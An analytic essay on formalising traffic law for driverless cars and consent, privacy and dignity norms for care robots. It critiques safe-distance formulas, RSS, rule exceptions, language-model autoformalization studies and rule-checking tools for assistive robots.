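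These results also count against setting thresholds from large samples of human driving, a proposal described in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). The proposal is justified on the ground that courts also judge reasonableness by normal behaviour. This may work well for lane changes, but if more than a third of drivers follow too closely, a threshold based on their behaviour would make the car follow too closely as well.

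Junctions need more rules, because vehicles arrive from several directions. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff give each traffic sign a priority value, so the car can work out who goes first by comparing two numbers. At a stop sign, the car must stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two German junctions satisfied this rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign and so satisfied it automatically. The rate among those that did pass one must have been lower, and many of them rolled slowly over the line.

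The junction rules also cover the yellow light, where the Dutch rules rely on what is "reasonable". The formula requires the car to stop if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². Braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres, so a car travelling at that speed should stop if it is 40 metres from the junction and may continue if it is 15 metres away.

A car can drive lawfully without a complete definition of "reasonable". Prakken points out that it needs only a policy for compliance, which can keep the car well inside the limits of the law without locating them exactly. This works when caution causes no legal problems, but it did for the Google car that drove too slowly.

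### How large is a safe distance?

The predicate "keeps safe distance" contains most of the rule's content, and it comes from school physics. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v²/(2a) metres. The rear car first travels at full speed for its reaction time t, and then brakes. The front car starts braking at once. To avoid a collision, the gap has to be at least the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

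safe gap = v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f) + v_r·t

Here r stands for the rear car and f for the front car. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the front car at 25 m/s (90 km/h), both can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car reacts in half a second. The rear car covers 15 metres before it starts to brake and another 56.3 metres while braking. The front car stops in 39.1 metres. The safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances, about 32 metres.

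The gap depends heavily on the assumptions. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is more realistic for a person, it grows to 62 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking of 10 m/s² for the following car and 10.5 m/s² for the one in front, which shrinks the gap to 24 metres. Braking at 10 m/s² takes good tyres and a dry road. All three results come from the same formula, so a regulator who approved the formula but let the manufacturer choose the parameters would leave the size of the gap largely up to the manufacturer.

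Manas and colleagues report a simpler test used in German practice, a rule of thumb that the following distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading, or 54 metres at 108 km/h. At any speed, that is the distance the car travels in 1.8 seconds. The formula would also give 54 metres, instead of 32, if the reaction time were about 1.2 seconds, so much of the difference comes from the car's faster reactions. A manufacturer could argue that 32 metres satisfies section 4(1) because the car could stop in time, but a police officer using the rule of thumb would conclude that the car was following much too closely.

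The formula is sometimes stricter than the rule of thumb. If the front car is doing only 15 m/s, the formula requires 57 metres, while the rule of thumb still gives 54 because it ignores the front car's speed. But if the rear car is doing 25 m/s and the front car 30 m/s, the formula gives a negative number, so any gap satisfies it. A car that drove one metre behind a faster one would comply until the front car slowed down. A court seems very unlikely to accept that, especially since the front car might hit something and stop far more abruptly than it could by braking.

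Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof. They stated traffic rules abstractly, gave each basic term a concrete meaning in a verified way, and generated monitoring code from the result. This method can prevent coding errors, such as typing a plus sign for a minus. People must still choose numbers such as the reaction time, and the proof would not protect against a value that is too optimistic for a car with a dirty sensor.

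### Degrees of compliance

Metric temporal logic, as Maierhofer and colleagues use it, shows only whether a car complies with a rule. Signal temporal logic can also measure how well it complies. For the distance rule, this measure is the margin, which is the actual gap minus the safe gap. In the first example above, a car 40 metres behind has a margin of about 8 metres, and one 28 metres behind has a margin of about minus 4. For a rule that must always hold, the score for the whole journey is the lowest margin at any moment, so one second of driving too close makes the score negative even if the car kept a safe distance the rest of the time.

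A planner can use these scores to choose a path that complies by a wide margin over one that barely complies. Manas and colleagues also describe a system in which a neural network uses the scores to predict other drivers' violations, based on how close each vehicle is to breaking each rule.

The score does not measure legal seriousness, though. A gap four metres too short counts the same at walking pace as on a motorway. Rules are also difficult to combine, because one margin is in metres and another in kilometres per hour. To compare them, an engineer has to decide how much speeding is as bad as being a metre too close, and the StVO's text on distance does not help with that.

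### A formal duty of care

Keeping a distance is part of a broader duty to drive carefully. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) cite the classic English definition of negligence from 1856, which is failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable person would not. They argue that a car that replaces a driver should be at least as safe as the driver would be expected to be.

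Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to put that duty into equations. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. It covers five principles most drivers would recognise. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way when another driver fails to give it. They should take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

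The RSS distance rule resembles the one above but uses more pessimistic assumptions. The rear car may accelerate throughout its reaction time and then brakes at a minimum rate or harder, while the front car brakes at a maximum rate or more gently. If the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² and both cars then brake at 8 m/s², the required gap in the example grows from 32 metres to 38. If the rear car is assumed to brake at only 4 m/s², the gap grows to 100 metres. When the gap is too small, the rear car has to brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again.

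A car that always responds in this way never causes a collision, as the model defines causing one. If all road users did so, there would be no collisions between them. This assumes that the car knows where everyone is and how fast they are moving, that its brakes perform as expected, and that other road users stay within the limits the model sets for them. If a child ran out faster than the model allows for, the car would not be to blame under RSS, but its owner would almost certainly still have to pay under Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act.

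In their paper on junctions, Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from national law. They are right about its origin, but this may matter less than it seems, because courts already apply a duty of care without a statute that lists everything a careful driver does. A regulator could adopt RSS as a partial description of that duty, but it would then have to choose the braking rates and reaction times itself or accept the manufacturer's.

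### Rules with exceptions

Many traffic rules are defeasible, which means that they hold unless an exception, or defeater, applies. Prakken shows how to formalise such rules with three articles of the Dutch traffic regulations (RVV), in simplified form:

- Article 3: if the car is on a public road, it must keep to the rightmost lane.
- Article 13: if the car is in a motorway traffic jam, it need not keep to the rightmost lane.
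- Article 82: if an authorised official directs the car to do something, it must do it.

In a traffic jam, Articles 3 and 13 contradict each other. One solution is to leave the rules as they are and add priorities between them. Article 13 prevails over Article 3 under the principle that a specific rule overrides a general one. Article 82 prevails over both because Article 84 gives priority to officials' instructions. This approach stays close to the legislation, so a lawyer can check it article by article.

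Priorities between articles are less convenient for an engineer, because no single article determines what the car should do if another with a higher priority may always apply. Prakken therefore suggests turning the priorities into explicit exceptions. Article 3 then requires the car to keep to the rightmost lane if it is on a public road and no exception to Article 3 applies. Separate rules create an exception when there is a traffic jam, or when an official directs the car out of the lane. An engineer who wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a jam can link that policy to Article 13, which has its own list of exceptions.

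It is easy to make a mistake even with three articles. Prakken's illustration gives an order to leave the rightmost lane as the exception to Article 13, but Article 13 already allows the car to leave that lane, so the two do not conflict. An order to stay in the rightmost lane during a jam does conflict with Article 13, but it is missing from the illustration. This mistake supports Prakken's own recommendation that software should do the compiling. When the law changes, engineers can then edit the version with priorities and compile it again.

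Compilation has two weaknesses. First, it works only if priorities between conflicting rules already exist. Article 54 requires drivers who are reversing, pulling out or changing lanes to give way to all other traffic, which conflicts with the general rules on right of way. The legislation did not resolve this conflict, so the Dutch Supreme Court had to in 2002. Until then, software would have had no basis for choosing between the rules.

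Second, the final form of Prakken's method treats each list of exceptions as complete, so an exception to Article 3 exists if and only if one of the listed conditions holds. That makes the rule easy to check, but the list would also have to include the general exception for danger under Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act. The program would then have to recognise danger, which is much harder than recognising a lane.

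The same thing happens in a German framework that Manas and colleagues describe. The basic rule forbids crossing a solid line, but an exception allows a car to cross it to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The system can then record that the car had a legal justification for crossing, but somebody still has to define caution. These exceptions keep the car within the law, whereas rulebooks rank rules for situations in which the car must break one of them.

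### Translation by language models

Engineers and lawyers wrote the German formulas by hand and covered only parts of the traffic code. Several research groups have tried to use language models for the rest.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on translating 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. In one baseline, the model received the rules in ordinary English, and in the other, it received them in a version of Logical English, which restricts wording and sentence structure to reduce ambiguity. Both included 19 worked examples.

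The team's own method used no examples. It had the model identify who must do what and when, describe the traffic scene, write the logic, and present the result with an explanation. Describing the scene supplied unstated facts that the rule depends on, such as that a solid line may separate traffic going in opposite directions. Reviewers judged 15 of the 20 translations correct (75%), compared with 12 (60%) from ordinary English and 11 (55%) from Logical English. The lead over ordinary English is only three rules, so a larger test might well change it.

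All three methods failed on a rule about narrow lanes, under which a driver who cannot overtake without crossing the solid line must not start overtaking. The translations lost the causal link between the narrow lane and the prohibition. Of their method's five failures, Zin and colleagues explain only this one. Two of the others involve rules that do not direct a driver to do anything, so they fit poorly into a format made for obligations, prohibitions and permissions. One states that crossing the line does not violate a separate ban on overtaking, and the other allows pedestrians to trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. The remaining two rules concern stopping near the line and parking on the verge. At least one baseline translated each of them correctly, so the model was capable of translating them.

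The model also made logical errors. It turned a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* left into one for traffic going straight ahead *and* left when translating from ordinary English. It tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into plain prohibitions, because Prolog has no built-in way to express time. It often captured an "unless" within a rule but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules prevails. When a rule required a safe distance, it produced a predicate called "safe_distance" with no number, which is not really a mistranslation because the law did not contain a number either.

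Researchers have tried newer models on larger sets of rules, but with different tests. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. Each model translated each rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver, a program that can determine whether two formulas are equivalent, compared the first formula with the last. The two were equivalent for 44.7% of the rules with Claude and 61.3% with GPT.

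When they did not match, the model tried to find and repair the faulty step. This raised the figures to 85.3% and 82.7%. In most cases, GPT identified the first step as the faulty one, wherever the error was. When Claude found the errors and GPT did everything else, the figure rose to 90.7%.

A match between the two formulas shows only that the model is consistent, not that the translation is correct. If the model drops a condition in the first translation, the condition will also be missing from the English version and the second formula, so the two formulas will still match. The rules that were hard to repair also tend to be legally important. Some suspend a duty under certain conditions, and the models restated the exception as a positive rule and then reversed its meaning. Others include a number that depends on something else, and the models often left out that dependency. Amrollahi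 and colleagues also translated each rule separately, although traffic laws often refer to one another.

In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between translations as part of their method. They translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words, four times each, using two models, each at two settings. All four translations had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 86.7% for a standard set of short robot instructions.

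The software then found sequences of events that one formula allowed and another did not. A panel of language-model judges decided which sequences the law permits, and the models that wrote the formulas revised them accordingly. This process settled on a formula for 107 sections. One formula was trivially true, so no sequence of events could violate it. For each of the other 106, people looked at one short sequence that the formula classed as a violation, and in 89 cases (84%) they agreed that it violated the law. An incorrect formula can pass this test, because it may miss other violations or forbid something lawful.

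One example that Saha and colleagues present as a success shows how this could happen. Virginia drivers must make way for emergency vehicles "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", and the formula expresses this with the operator "eventually". A driver who held up an ambulance for a minute before pulling over would also satisfy "eventually", taken by itself. A reviewer shown only the example of a driver who never pulled over would have approved the formula, because it correctly treats that as a violation.

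The problem also arises outside traffic law. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared how different language models turned the same EU regulation into formulas and found that the results could differ substantially. It recommends such comparisons to help experts review the formulas, since a comparison shows where formulas differ but not which one is right.

The figures of 75%, 85% and 84% measure different things: correctness as judged by reviewers, consistency, and success on a single test case. They therefore do not show how much better the newer models are than GPT-4.1. Stronger models have since appeared, and errors of logic will probably become rarer. But section 4(1) gives no distance in metres, so even a perfect translator could not find one there. A model could output 32 or 54 metres, but choosing a distance is a legal decision, which Maierhofer's team made with lawyers'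 advice.

### What the formulas leave out

A car can apply a traffic rule written as a formula only if something else supplies the facts. Sartor and colleagues encode the junction rules of the British Highway Code in Logical English and Prolog, and simulated cars check these rules before entering a junction. The researchers state explicitly that their system assumes the cars' sensor readings are correct. If they are, a car can reliably apply the rule that it must stop behind the line at a stop sign, but on a real road its sensors might miss a sign behind a tree.

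Small errors matter even in the simplest formula. In the example of the two cars, if the rear car's sensors measure the front car's speed as 26 m/s when it is 25, the calculated safe gap is 3 metres too short. An engineer can allow for this with a larger margin, but errors in identifying things are harder to allow for. Dutch drivers, for example, must not cut across a funeral procession. In a formula, "funeral procession" is a single predicate, just like "same lane", but it can't be defined geometrically because a funeral procession may look much like any other line of slow cars. People recognise one from the hearse, the flowers and the dark clothes, and perhaps from having passed a church.

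The police officer at the red light presents the same difficulty. Maierhofer and colleagues expressly leave police officers' signals, pedestrians and cyclists out of their junction rules, and they assume that the car has a clear view of the junction. Their traffic-light formula forbids crossing on red and makes no exception for officers, so a car that treated it as absolute would stay still when an officer waved it through. Adding the exception takes one line, as Prakken's version of Article 82 shows, but the car must still distinguish an officer from a builder in a yellow jacket.

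Prakken's description of what cars could recognise relies on reports from 2014 to 2016, and the technology has improved since then. Some of the problem remains, because a recognition system typically produces probabilities and the formula needs a yes or a no. Suppose a car at a red light is 80% sure that the person waving it through is a police officer. If the designer requires 90% certainty, the car will sometimes disobey a real officer, but if 70% is enough, it will sometimes drive through a red light because a passer-by waved. The designer's choice of threshold affects how lawfully the car behaves as much as any formula does. McLachlan and colleagues try to represent this uncertainty by turning yes-or-no rules into a Bayesian network, a model that calculates with probabilities, but the car must still either go or stay.

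Even a car with perfect perception could not apply an exception that was missing from its instructions. Prakken gives the example of a driver who safely passes a red light to get a wounded person to hospital. Dutch law can excuse this under a general principle that people may break a criminal rule when necessary to protect a legitimate interest. The principle is not in the traffic regulations, so a list of exceptions compiled from them would omit it. The programmer could add it, but the car would then have to judge what is necessary and which interests are legitimate.

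Software could in theory learn such exceptions from court decisions. Prakken doubts that this would work for traffic accidents, because it would require many decided cases, a stable set of relevant factors and little inconsistency between judgments. Dutch case law does not meet these conditions. He thinks a more promising approach is for government, industry and perhaps insurers to agree on standards for how cars should behave. Such standards could specify the safe distance and how to respond to a yellow light, but they would also cover only the situations their drafters thought of. The German duty to stop and consult a human supervisor would not help the wounded passenger either, because this car can lawfully wait for the light to turn green and then continue.

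## How are consent, privacy and dignity turned into rules for a care robot?

Engineers who formalise traffic law can start with written rules for drivers, but care law contains much less that they can translate into logic. English regulations, for example, require care providers to ensure people's privacy and support their autonomy, but they do not cover when a robot should open the bedroom curtains. Somebody has to write that rule before engineers can formalise it.

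Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists at the University of York and their collaborators elsewhere have developed a method for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms into rules that software can check. A SLEEC rule states what the robot must do when something happens, and each "unless" adds an exception, called a defeater.

### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues applied the method to a proposed robot that helps people dress at home. The designers list the robot's capabilities, because it cannot follow a rule that depends on something it can't sense or do. This robot has cameras that estimate the user's posture, speech recognition, a touch screen, and a connection that lets it open and close the curtains. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls, and the robot can call a human support team.

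The designers also choose the principles that matter for the task, here benefiting the user, avoiding harm, and respecting autonomy and privacy. A robot can't sense autonomy directly, so they use the user's assent and instructions as proxies, which it can detect through speech recognition. They divide privacy into the protection of personal data and visual privacy, which the robot can protect by closing the curtains. This step can affect the robot's design as well as its rules. For example, its line to the support team is voice-only because the user may be undressed when it calls.

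Each link between a proxy and a capability suggests a preliminary rule, such as one that makes the robot open the curtains whenever the user asks. Users, carers, lawyers and other stakeholders then look for cases in which the rule would do harm. In the worked example, they realise that people outside might see an undressed user. They add an exception, called a defeater, so that the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why if the user is undressed. They then notice that this refusal could cause serious distress, and add a second defeater that makes the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

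The finished rule is legally questionable. The privacy at stake is the user's own, and an adult with capacity may make choices that others think unwise. Yet the robot refuses a calm user who knows that the neighbours can see in and wants daylight anyway, while it obeys a highly distressed user, whose capacity is, if anything, more doubtful. The robot could instead point out that the user is undressed, ask again, and then follow the instruction.

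Townsend and colleagues label both exceptions ethical and social. The only example they label purely legal is "collect only minimum personal information". That is still a standard, because it does not specify how much information is the minimum. They accept that no list of exceptions will be complete, and suggest another exception for opening the curtains at night with the lights off. They would stop adding exceptions when another round no longer increases anyone's confidence in the rule.

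Even the word "unless" needs a precise meaning before a machine can use it. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It means that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. It also suggests that she stays away if she is in Rome, but that isn't part of its meaning, because she might join remotely. They therefore translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", and "in which case C" as a separate statement, "if B, then C". The curtain rule becomes:

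(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here a means the user asks the robot to open the curtains, d means the user is dressed, and h means the user is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n), and to explain why (s). Exactly one of the three parts applies whenever the user asks.

On this reading, the rule "Help the person unless they refuse" only removes the robot's duty to help when the person refuses, so a robot that helped anyway would not break it. To protect the refusal, the rule must add "in which case do not help".

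### A fall and a smoke alarm

The rules for ALMI, the prototype home-assistance robot, do contain an explicit ban of this kind. ALMI is a mobile robot with an arm, intended for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its developers chose two uses together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps to cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls for help after a fall or a fire. Calinescu and colleagues use three of its rules as examples:

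- R1: at mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- R2: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: when someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

R2 and R3 can conflict, although each rule looks reasonable by itself. For example, the robot might find someone on the floor who doesn't want help, and the smoke alarm might sound a minute later.

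| Minutes after the fall | Event | Smoke rule (R2) | Fall rule (R3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does not assent to a call | Does not apply yet | Forbids calling until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Requires a call by minute 3 | Still forbids calling |
| 3 | The deadline for the smoke rule passes | Broken if the robot has not called | Broken if the robot has called |
| 4 | The ban ends | A call is now a minute late | Allows a call |

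The robot has to break one of the rules if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If the alarm sounds two and a half minutes after the fall, the robot can obey both rules but must wait 90 seconds before reporting a possible fire. Calinescu and colleagues set the ban on calling at four minutes in their table of rules, but refer to three minutes when they discuss the conflict. They suggest reducing it to one minute, which would always leave the robot at least a minute to call before the smoke rule's deadline. Any ban shorter than two minutes would also remove the conflict.

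R3 also forbids the call when the person is unconscious and so cannot assent. The solution is to add a second condition, so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive. The revised rule combines both changes:

- R3′: when someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case do not call within 1 minute.

The robot now needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use trained perception software to check for a response. This would mean more watching and listening in the person's home, so the change protects life but somewhat reduces privacy.

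### Does the revised rule respect a refusal?

R3′ protects a responsive person's refusal for only one minute. If someone with capacity slips, is unhurt and says no, the robot could still call emergency support 61 seconds after the fall without breaking the rule. R3′ also does not require a call once the minute is up. If someone with a head injury is awake and says no but lacks the capacity to make that decision, the robot could follow the rule and never call anyone.

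The legal risk is limited for a phone call. But if a designer used the same pattern for dressing, the robot might take hold of a person's arm a minute after they refused, which could be battery.

Assent is also different from legally valid consent. A robot can register a "yes" from someone who does not understand the question, but in law a person consents only if they have the capacity to decide. A mistaken "yes" hardly matters for an emergency call, since it brings help, but it is a serious problem if the robot is offering a new medicine. R3′ also has the opposite problem, because it treats any responsive person who does not say yes as refusing. Someone who groans, or asks who is speaking, gets the same one-minute delay as someone who clearly says no.

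A better rule would ban the call for as long as a competent refusal stands, but the rule language makes this difficult. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the language. Under this definition, each ban lasts for a set time, and a rule's conditions are judged as they stood when the triggering event occurred. So if a woman on the floor says no and changes her mind 30 seconds later, the original R3 would still forbid the call for another three and a half minutes, and R3′ for another 30 seconds. The shorter ban does less harm here, but only because it gives less weight to her initial refusal.

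Calinescu and colleagues contrast a robot's decisions, which take fractions of a second, with consent, which they describe as an ongoing process that needs renewal only over days or weeks. That interval may be right for consent to data processing, but it is wrong for dressing, where a person may withdraw consent while the sleeve is halfway up their arm.

The implementation they describe also differs from R3′. It uses a guardrail, software that constrains the robot's actions while the robot is running. The guardrail blocks the call unless the person assents or a higher-priority event occurs, such as the smoke alarm. Read literally, it has no time limit and no exception for someone who is unresponsive, so it would bring back the fault that the team had just removed. Giving the smoke alarm priority is still a good idea, because it would resolve the conflict with R2 without limiting the protection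 of every refusal to one minute.

### From checked rules to a checked design

A badly designed robot can still break a sound set of rules, so Calinescu and colleagues also check the design. Engineers draw the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and a program searches the resulting model for any sequence of events that would violate a rule.

In the example, the engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The robot announces a meal and goes to fetch the ingredients. Someone then falls. The robot continues its errand for three minutes before abandoning it, then takes another two minutes to get the person's assent and call for help. The call comes five minutes after the fall, which breaks R3's four-minute limit.

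The engineers can correct the order of priorities, but the errand accounts for only three of the five minutes. The time the robot spends getting an answer also counts under R3. If the person is hard of hearing or confused, the conversation alone could use up much of the limit, so the engineers would have to decide when the robot should stop asking.

This kind of check can cover every sequence of events in the model, but not the robot's perception. If the robot mistakes a person on the floor for a heap of blankets, the event that triggers R3 never occurs, so the robot does nothing and still complies with the rule.

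### What the checking tools found

Three rules are few enough to check by hand, but the full ALMI set has 39. Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that turns rules into logic and uses a solver to look for faults, on nine sets with 233 rules in total. The sets included rules for ALMI, a dressing robot, hospital triage, and cars that give way to emergency vehicles. The tool took less than a minute per set.

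| Fault | Meaning | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Situational conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey all the rules | 20 |
| Redundancy | A rule adds nothing to the others | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the system is meant to do | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that people had listed as a concern | 38 |

These figures add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. The ALMI set had three conflicts and one insufficiency. The dressing robot's 31 rules, with 39 defeaters in total, had one conflict and one insufficiency. No rule conflicted with the others in every situation, probably because the teams had already reviewed their rules by hand. The remaining conflicts were hard to spot because they arose only in particular circumstances, such as when a smoke alarm goes off just after a fall.

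An example from the same paper shows how rules can be over-restrictive. One rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Together, they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the designers also want it to stay for at least half an hour, it cannot do so without breaking a rule.

Over half the faults were insufficiencies, which the tool can find only if somebody has described the unwanted behaviour. The same is true of over-restriction. Someone had to specify that the robot should be able to get help for an unconscious person before ALMI's checkers could show that R3 abandons such a person.

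The tool also leaves some legal questions to its users. The people who wrote the rules discussed whether it would be bad if patients could disconnect the sensors that track their health. Software can show that a set of rules allows this, but a patient with capacity may be entitled to refuse monitoring. If so, it would be a mistake to add a rule that prevents the patient from disconnecting the sensors.

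Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All co-authored the paper but worked separately from the tool's developers. They understood the tool's explanations and usually fixed a fault by adding a rule. They wanted more help finding solutions, and wanted to use the tool while writing rules instead of afterwards. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editing environment that lets people do this, and reports a preliminary study of eight stakeholders. Neither group was large enough to represent the patients and carers who would live with the rules.

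### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

Most of this work happens before anyone switches the robot on, but De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built a system, SLEEC@run.time, that applies the rules while the robot works (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). It is a separate layer of software around the robot's ordinary program. One part turns sensor readings into conditions, so that a temperature of 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm". Another works out which duties apply, and a third sends the corresponding tasks to the robot, where they override what it had planned. Because the rules are separate from the ordinary program, the operator can replace them without rebuilding the robot.

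The team wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. In 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, the system chose the expected duty every time. The average delay was 76 milliseconds, which is negligible for this work. The delay grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses in the rules, but the system can easily handle a set this small.

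The tests supplied the conditions directly, so they did not show whether the robot could recognise a tired patient or an open door. The expected answers also came from the rules themselves, so a bad rule could pass. The exercise rule is an example. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions, in this order:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
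2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to proceed.
3. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The software considers each exception only if the earlier ones apply. A patient who completes every repetition and then feels a sharp knee pain would therefore be due for the next exercise, and the test would count that as correct. De Sanctis and colleagues intended the order to prevent unnecessary interruptions, and say the robot's main program should deal with severe problems. A less severe injury could still go unreported because the patient had completed every repetition.

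Only one of the nine rules is labelled legal. It tells the robot to share a patient's medical or training data with anyone who asks, unless the patient has not consented or the person asking has no authorisation. The team showed the rules to four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, and the academics disagreed about this exception. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. Another argued that it merely reflected a legal requirement, and the team adopted that view. The two views are compatible, because the law requires consent largely because it values self-determination.

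Some other rules also seem to need a legal label. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they cannot eat, unless their glucose is low. In its notes, the team records this as a loss of dignity and autonomy for the sake of the patient's health. The law would normally let a patient with capacity decide whether to eat.

The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype could not enforce R3′ because it does not yet implement the time limits on which R3′ depends.

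### Putting the law first

Borboni and colleagues give the law a more prominent place in their design for home rehabilitation. Their system uses an ontology, a machine-readable description of the people, activities, data and norms involved and how they relate. It ranks norms by source on seven levels, from highest to lowest: binding law, regulators' guidance, mandatory standards, recognised guidelines, institutional policies, clinical protocols and the device's own rules. Higher norms override lower ones, so a hospital's exercise protocol cannot displace the requirement for consent.

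The system treats missing evidence as a reason to stop. It first checks that its description of the planned activity is consistent, for example that no action is both mandatory and prohibited. It then looks for the required records, such as valid consent for the specific purpose. Finally, it allows the activity, blocks it, or allows it with precautions. If there is no evidence that people find a caregiver's instructions readable, for instance, the system may allow the task but add a guided tutorial.

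This is safer than the humanoid robot's data-sharing rule, which allows sharing by default unless an exception stops it. That system treats consent as either true or false, so its engineers would have to decide how to handle a missing record. Borboni and colleagues' system also explains each decision and names the norm responsible, which would help a patient or a court to challenge it.

Ranking norms by source works well when the law conflicts with something less important, but not when two parts of the law conflict. In the kitchen-floor case, the protection of life and the right to refuse help rank equally because both come from binding law. A single provision of the English regulation on dignity requires care providers to ensure privacy and support autonomy, the two values that conflict in the curtain rule. The designers would still have to decide which prevails, or have the robot ask a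 human.

### Learning when to accept a refusal

In all these designs, people write the exceptions. *Machine Ethics*, a 2007 article by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes an earlier program that was meant to learn how to weigh a refusal from cases on which ethicists agreed. For each possible action, the program received scores for how far the action satisfied or violated the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy. It then looked for a general principle that fitted the ethicists' judgements. According to the principle it found, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and would either cause harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

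The Andersons applied the same approach to a system that reminds people to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how many hours each would take to happen. If the patient refuses a dose, the system can accept the refusal, remind them again later or notify the doctor. It gives the duty to prevent harm more weight as the danger grows.

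This treats time more sensibly than R3′, which applies the same one-minute ban to every fall. A missed vitamin tablet might never justify contacting the doctor, whereas a missed heart drug might justify it within hours. With the examples, the designers also don't have to choose a threshold for each medicine by hand, although the doctor still has to supply the estimates.

But the system learned from ethicists, and the law treats refusals differently. An adult with capacity may refuse treatment even if the refusal will be fatal, so the amount of harm cannot by itself justify overriding the refusal. The Andersons' system avoids the most serious legal problem because it never forces anyone to swallow a tablet. However, it tells a doctor about the refusal, which the patient may not want. A designer could deal with this by asking the patient at the start, when their capacity is not in doubt, whom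 the system may tell about missed doses.

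## What should the machine do when legal rules conflict or obeying one would cause harm?

Designers can borrow the methods lawyers use to settle conflicts between rules. Two general principles are that higher law overrides lower law and that specific rules override general ones. Dutch traffic law adds its own priorities, which Prakken lists. Traffic signs prevail over the general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and traffic lights over signs about giving way. If two speed limits apply, the lower one counts. Officials' instructions outrank all of these.

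A machine can apply these priorities without understanding why they exist. Dutch drivers must give way to traffic from the right, but drivers on unpaved roads must give way to those on paved ones, and everybody must give way to trams. So a car on a paved road may go ahead of a tractor coming from a dirt track on its right, but not ahead of a tram. Drivers must also keep junctions clear, but a car should stop in the middle of one if a police officer orders it to.

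Leenes and Lucivero expected some conflicts to be too subtle for such principles to resolve. Prakken thinks the priority rules and Dutch case law can generally handle conflicts that arise in traffic. He is probably right about conflicts between two traffic rules, because the drafters deliberately separated general rules from their exceptions.

### Necessity

Priorities between rules don't help when only one rule applies and obeying it does harm, as in Prakken's example of the wounded passenger at a red light. To use the defence of necessity there, a car would have to judge whether the injury is serious enough for a minute's delay to matter, whether the junction is clear, and whether there is a better option, such as meeting an ambulance. A human driver makes these judgements on the spot, and a court may review them months later. The manufacturer of a driverless car has to decide in advance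 whether the car will ever pass a red light for this reason, and on what evidence. If a passenger's word is enough, some people will falsely claim an emergency when they are late for work.

Prakken uses the example to answer the worry that a law-abiding car would ignore good ethical reasons for breaking a rule. He argues that most such reasons already fit a general legal exception. That is a fair defence of the law, but a car can apply the exception only if its software includes it.

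### Choosing which rule to break

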